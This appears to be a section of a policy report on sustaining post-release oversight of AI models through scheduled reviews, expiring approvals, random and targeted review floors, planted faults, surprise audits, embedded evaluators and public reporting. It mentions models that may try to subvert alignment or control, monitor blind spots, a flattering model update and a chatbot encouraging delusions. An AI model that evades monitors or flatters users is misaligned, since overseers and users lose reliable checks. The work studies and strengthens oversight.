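A well-written safety case makes it easier to see when scrutiny is fading, though it doesn't prevent it from fading. If Wren's case promises a monthly test and the developer stops running it, the missing results are a clear sign of neglect. Without the promise, an outsider couldn't tell whether the developer had stopped testing or had never planned to continue. A vague promise to update the case "if necessary" wouldn't help, because the developer could always say no update had been necessary.

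Outsiders can notice the missing results only if they have access to the safety case. Companies that follow the EU Code give the AI Office something similar to a list of defeaters, but they don't have to publish it. A developer could share the full case with an independent reviewer and publish a short list of the case's main assumptions, with the date each was last checked. This would reveal neglect without giving attackers details of the safeguards.

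For people to keep checking a safety case, someone must also have the authority to act on what they find. Goemans and colleagues list the developer's strong incentive not to withdraw a model as a defeater in their template. If Wren's score rises to 31, its developer might be tempted to raise the limit to 35. Requiring an outside reviewer to approve any change to the limit would make that harder, especially if Wren had to go offline until the reviewer agreed.

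## Which arrangements keep checking going after a pass?

Checking can fade after a pass because a rule allows it, because evaluators move to the next model, because people stop paying attention, or because they rely on an old model's result when assessing a new one. No single arrangement prevents all four, so a developer needs several. Most of the possible arrangements come from other industries and have little or no track record in AI.

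### Reviews set by the calendar

Developers do most of their evaluations just before a release. This is convenient because they are already preparing a system card, and the prospect of a delay gives them a reason to finish the tests. But staff tend to rush any test that could hold up a release. Release tests also come too late to prevent some dangers from internal use, since staff may have used the model for months. And if rules apply only at release, people may start to assume that an unreleased model is safe.

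Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the attack on Hugging Face as a recent example of one that testing the final version of a model couldn't have prevented, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and testing the model alone can't reveal gaps in those procedures.

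A company with a calendar review would assess all the models it uses or sells on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, including those it hasn't released. A late review doesn't delay any product, so there is less reason to rush. Evaluators also can't just move on to the newest model, because the older ones are due for review on the same date.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the period from February 16 to March 16 rather than a particular model release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to those models' raw chains of thought. The pilot shows that such reviews are practical, but it doesn't show that companies would keep volunteering for them.

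Full reviews take a lot of time. The EU Code considers 20 business days suitable for most evaluations. At that length, reviewing one model every quarter would take a team 80 business days a year, and reviewing six models that often would occupy about two teams full-time. Reviewing similar models together would save time, but it would bring back the problem of judging one model by another's result.

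With quarterly reviews, a company might also start using a dangerous model the day after a review, and nobody would assess it for three months. Scheduled reviews therefore work only if current safeguards are strong enough for any model the company might plausibly train in the next several months. The faster AI improves, the harder it is to maintain that margin and the more often the company has to review. Major changes to a model still need to trigger a review of their own.

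### Approvals that expire

If a company misses a scheduled review, its models normally stay in use. If approvals expire, the developer loses permission unless someone renews it, so a model can't stay in use just because nobody reviewed it. European drug authorisations work this way for their first five years. An AI model's approval might last for six months or a billion uses, whichever came first. A model used 1 million times a day would need renewal after six months, while one used 20 million times a day would need it after 50 days.

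Officials may hesitate to enforce an expiry date that would cause serious disruption. If an evaluation is late, a hospital that depends on Heron can't easily stop using it overnight. American regulators have let many drugs stay on the market while companies finished overdue trials, so a threat to withdraw an AI model might not be credible either. Milder penalties would be easier to impose. For example, a developer whose approval expired might have to stop accepting new customers, disconnect the model from the web or return to the level of monitoring it used in the first month.

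Renewal can also become a formality if the developer only repeats the same tests, so each renewal should include some new ones.

### A minimum level of sampled review

A minimum rate of sampled review limits how much a step-down rule can reduce checking. Suppose people use Wren, the small hypothetical model from the previous section, 1 million times a day. It fails seriously once in every 100,000 uses, or ten times a day. Reviewers read a random sample, spend two minutes on each use and recognise every failure they see.

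| Share of uses reviewed | Reviews a day | Staff hours a day | Average time to reach a failure | Average failures by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 333 | 10 days | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 33 | 100 days | 1,000 |
| None | 0 | 0 | Never | No limit |

Bad luck can make these delays much longer. Reviewing 1% of uses has a 5% chance of taking more than 30 days to reach a failure, and reviewing 0.1% has the same chance of taking more than 300 days. If reviewers recognise only half the failures they see, the average delays double.

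The average number of failures before discovery depends only on the share of uses reviewed, not on the total number of uses, which is a good reason to set the floor as a percentage. If Wren's use fell to 10,000 a day, a 0.1% floor would require only ten reviews, or 20 minutes' work.

Reviewers can find known kinds of failure faster by concentrating on suspicious cases. Suppose an automated monitor flags 10,000 of Wren's daily uses, including eight of the day's ten failures. Someone who reads 500 flagged cases a day will find a failure in 2.5 days on average. But reading flagged cases won't reveal a new kind of failure that the monitor never flags. If that failure also happened once in 100,000 uses, reading another 500 cases a day, chosen at random from all uses, would find one after about 200 days. A developer therefore needs some random reviews even when targeted ones find many more failures.

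The weekly sample in Utah's acne pilot is an example of a floor, but the pilot is too new to show how well the floor works. Privacy is a bigger obstacle than cost. Reviewers would read many harmless and sometimes intimate conversations, and customers such as hospitals may refuse to let the developer see them. In those cases, the customer's own staff could review the conversations. Automated reviewers could also read far more uses, with people checking a sample of their decisions.

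### Statistical tests that increase checking again

Someone has to decide when the results of these reviews are bad enough to justify more checking. Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to make this decision with a formal statistical test, choosing in advance how large a fall in performance they could tolerate and how often they would accept a false alarm. The proposal is for tools that make medical predictions, not for language models. The test also requires knowing the right answers, which can be expensive to obtain.

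Checking results repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. If a team runs a test every week, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. Sequential tests account for this. One of them, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), updates a running score as each result comes in.

Suppose Wren's developer accepts minor failures, such as ignoring a customer's instruction, in one of every 1,000 uses, but wants to act if the rate reaches one in 200. A failure is five times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, and about 400 clean reviews cancel out the evidence from one failure. The developer therefore adds 400 points to a score for each minor failure and subtracts one for each clean review, but keeps the score from falling below zero. When the score reaches 2,000, checking automatically goes back up.

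| Actual rate of minor failures | Average time to reach 2,000 points, at 1,000 reviews a day |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (acceptable) | About six years |
| 1 in 500 | About a month |
| 1 in 200 | About two days |

The test takes almost no extra work once the reviews are under way, and it removes the temptation to explain away each failure separately. But a developer shouldn't wait for 2,000 points after a failure that could have killed someone, so serious failures need a separate rule. Staff could also keep the score low by classifying borderline cases as clean. If reviewers stopped paying attention, the score would stay low and falsely reassure the developer.

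### Planted faults

Airports deal with this problem by showing security screeners fake threats. Software inserts the image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray picture of a real bag. If the screener raises the alarm, the software displays a message that the threat was fake. If the screener misses it, the software records the miss and notifies the screener.

Psychologists have repeatedly found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. A reviewer who reads 500 of Wren's uses a day would see a serious failure only about once in 200 days. If the developer planted bad answers in 1% of cases, the reviewer would see five a day. The developer could also estimate what share of failures its reviewers notice. If they caught 70 of 100 planted answers, they would probably be catching between 61% and 79% of similar failures. At 70%, reviewing 0.1% of uses would take an average of 143 days to find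 a serious failure, instead of 100.

Planted faults would probably measure attention to AI models, because Anthropic used a similar method in its experiment with Claude Code. That experiment doesn't show whether planted faults keep attention up, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. The flight simulator studies are more encouraging, because people watched more carefully when the automation's reliability varied.

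The planted faulty answers have to be realistic. If they are all cruder than real failures, reviewers may learn to spot them and still miss the real ones. A developer could use disguised copies of failures from past incidents and change them regularly. The software must also remove the planted answers before anyone acts on them or counts them in the running score.

### Unannounced audits

Companies can prepare for an audit if they know when it is coming. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, checked PIP's quality system but announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the evidence. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusually many ruptured implants.

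In 2013, the European Commission recommended that certifiers also visit manufacturers without warning. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires such a visit at least once every five years. Visits this infrequent can miss a long fraud. If an auditor visits on one random day in a five-year period, a two-year fraud within that period has only a 40% chance of being under way that day, and the auditor would also have to look in the right place to find it.

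An AI auditor could test a model through ordinary customer accounts. The developer couldn't prepare a special version for the auditor, and the model might have fewer clues that it was being tested. This could take little more than a few days' work and the usual fees for using the model. The auditor could also ask for the monitoring logs from a randomly chosen week to see whether anyone had investigated the alerts.

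In a surprise test, an auditor who asks for help with a weapon looks like a criminal, so the developer might block the account or call the police. One solution is to tell a few people at the company about the audit, but not the staff who run the monitoring. Auditors also need legal protection and strict rules for handling any dangerous answers they get.

### Protected budgets and separate teams

The FDA's early fee system showed that money for reviewing new products can easily crowd out monitoring of old ones. An AI developer could prevent this by reserving part of each model's evaluation budget for the year after release. If the budget were $10 million and the developer reserved 30%, the team would have $3 million that managers couldn't spend on the next release. If the team didn't need all of it, the developer could make the rest available for other work at the end of the year.

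A separate team to check released models would help with the conflict of interest that David Graham described in the Vioxx case. It would need access to the original evaluators and the power to order new tests without their permission. Otherwise, it might find problems that nobody had to fix.

### Outside assessors inside the company

Some AI companies have started letting outsiders work alongside their staff. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting "employee-like access". Сизов (2026) reports in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that METR's six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compares the researchers to the examiners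 regulators place in the largest banks.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, describes its own terms similarly in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

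| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| What the company can keep out of reports | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
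| Can the assessor say how this affected its report? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI has to approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Transluce will publish a list of the requests OpenAI refused. It will also give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can hear complaints about the company.

Apollo Research has more time and a larger subject. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that a team of six will examine whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. The team will look at training, evaluations and use inside OpenAI, and at whether monitors could detect the relevant reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the team can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes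 it independently. He welcomes the pilot and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise.

METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for just over 11 weeks, or roughly half a person-year, and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but didn't pay it. METR could disagree with Anthropic in public, as it did in its review of the August risk report.

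But readers couldn't check most of METR's reasoning about how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. For that assessment, which began two months before the October announcement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it didn't want to help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that evidence was missing, so readers knew how much they had to take on trust.

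Embedded assessors can see whether staff still read alerts and whether promised tests take place, which outsiders usually can't. But the OpenAI pilots focus on training, evaluations and internal use, and Apollo's and Transluce's pilots end within months, so they are unlikely to show whether OpenAI still monitors a model a year after release. METR's ongoing access to Anthropic is better suited to this, if METR spends some of its time on older models.

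Assessors who work at a company may also become too close to it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from assessing Anthropic. These are strong reasons not to rely on METR alone, but they don't justify removing assessors who have already published disagreements.

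Funding is another weakness. METR relies on donations and accepts only access to models and free use of them from AI companies. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic, by contrast, pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, although it has said that pooled or government funding would be better. With pooled funding, companies would pay into a common fund that someone else controlled, so an evaluator wouldn't lose its income by criticising one of them. A public body could also appoint evaluators for fixed terms, which would make them harder to dismiss.

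### Reports from the public

People outside the company may notice problems that its checks don't cover. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which anyone affected by an AI model can report a bad experience. The organisation running the system looks for patterns across the reports, having decided in advance which ones would require action.

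Two American reporting systems show why it matters to look for patterns across reports. The vaccine safety system VAERS is used to look for side effects that people report unusually often. Analysis of its data helped establish that heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination was mainly a risk for younger men. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, by contrast, passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Dai and colleagues know of no law or enforcement action that resulted from those complaints, although researchers have found worrying patterns in them.

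OpenAI already receives a lot of informal feedback. Complaints about the flattering GPT-4o update spread widely on Twitter, where likes and reposts showed how many people had the same problem. OpenAI responded more decisively to these than to reports on Reddit that ChatGPT was encouraging "spiritual delusions". The delusions were probably harder to fix, but Dai and colleagues suspect that where people posted also mattered. A formal feedback system would depend less on whether a fault was funny or shocking enough to share.

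The developer can investigate reports fastest because it has the logs, but it may prefer to ignore the reports. A government body or nonprofit would know less about the model but could use publicity or legal pressure. A public reporting system run by an outside body whose questions the developer had to answer would combine some of these strengths.

Users won't report every failure. A criminal who gets useful help with a cyberattack won't complain, and a patient may never discover that a model's advice was wrong. The number of reports can also mislead. If complaints about a model fall from 100 to 40 a month while its users fall from 10 million to 2 million, the complaint rate has doubled, from 10 to 20 per million users.

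Developers should therefore decide before release what they will count and what they will compare it with. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, give the example of self-driving cars. US crash reports are useful for spotting incidents, but they can include duplicates and don't show how far each company's cars have driven. A study of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars could estimate a crash rate because it had the company's mileage. Its comparison with human drivers still depended on choosing people who drove in comparable conditions.

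An AI developer might record how often a model is used, for what kinds of task, and with which tools connected. Setting up these records before release is far easier than reconstructing them afterwards, when some of the data would be lost. Doing so early also makes it harder to choose a flattering comparison once the results are in.

### Would checking old models take effort from riskier new ones?

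The best argument against continued checking is that testers' time is scarce. A new model may be more capable and less well understood, so an hour of testing might do more good there than on an old one. This is often true of expert evaluations. Repeating an expensive trial every quarter on an unchanged, weaker model would probably be a waste.

This argument is much less convincing as a reason to stop reviewing an old model altogether. Suppose Wren and a newer model each have 1 million uses a day. Reviewers read 0.1% of Wren's uses, which takes 33 hours of work a day, and 1% of the newer model's, which takes 333. If the developer moved all of Wren's reviewers to the newer model, the average time to discover a one-in-100,000 failure there would fall from 10 days to about 9. Discovering a failure that rare in Wren takes 100 days on average with its current reviewers, and without them it would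 be discovered only if someone outside noticed.

If both models had such a flaw, and the developer fixed each flaw as soon as it was found, the move would prevent about nine failures in the newer model but allow nearly 2,700 more in Wren over a year. The newer model would have to be almost 300 times as risky as Wren for the move to reduce expected harm, counting both the chance of a flaw and the harm from each failure. Some models might be, but a developer would need good evidence before assuming it.

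A combined schedule can free most of the effort without giving up the last part. Under this example, every new model begins at the starting level, even if it closely resembles an older one:

| Check | Starting level | Floor | What returns it to the starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random review | 1% of uses | 0.1% of uses | One serious failure, or 2,000 points for minor ones |
| Planted faults | 1% of reviewed cases | 1% of reviewed cases | No reduction allowed |
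| Automated tests with the latest attacks | Monthly | Quarterly | A score close to the safety limit, or a new jailbreak that works |
| Full evaluation, including outsiders | Before wide internal use, and again before release | Approval expires after 12 months | New tools, weaker safeguards or a serious flaw in a related model |
| Unannounced audit | Within six months of release | Once a year | Missing logs or alerts that nobody investigated |

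The developer could reduce random review only after at least 30 days and 300,000 reviews without a serious failure. Reviewers would also have to catch at least 70% of the planted faults, and the model's tools, users and safeguards would have to be much the same as before. The separate team would then decide whether to allow the reduction, but any increase would be automatic, as in factory inspection. Random review would also go back up if reviewers later caught fewer than half of the planted faults, because a clean record would then be weak evidence of safety.

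By the rule of three, 300,000 clean reviews would put the failure rate below 1 in 100,000, or below about 1 in 70,000 if reviewers catch 70% of failures. That could still mean 14 serious failures a day. If a failure could kill someone, this would be far too many, and the developer should stay at the higher level for longer or limit what the model can do.

Stepping down to lighter checking would free 300 of the 333 staff hours a day for newer models. The developer would need to be able to restore those hours, which would take about 38 reviewers working eight-hour days. A protected reserve of reviewers could cover one model at a time. If several models needed more checking at once, the developer could restrict their use until it had enough reviewers. It could also retire old models, which saves more effort than neglecting them.

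This schedule works only while the developer can see and control how people use the model. A developer that publishes the weights can still run new attacks on its own copy, collect reports from the public and warn users about flaws, but it needs a much larger safety margin before release.
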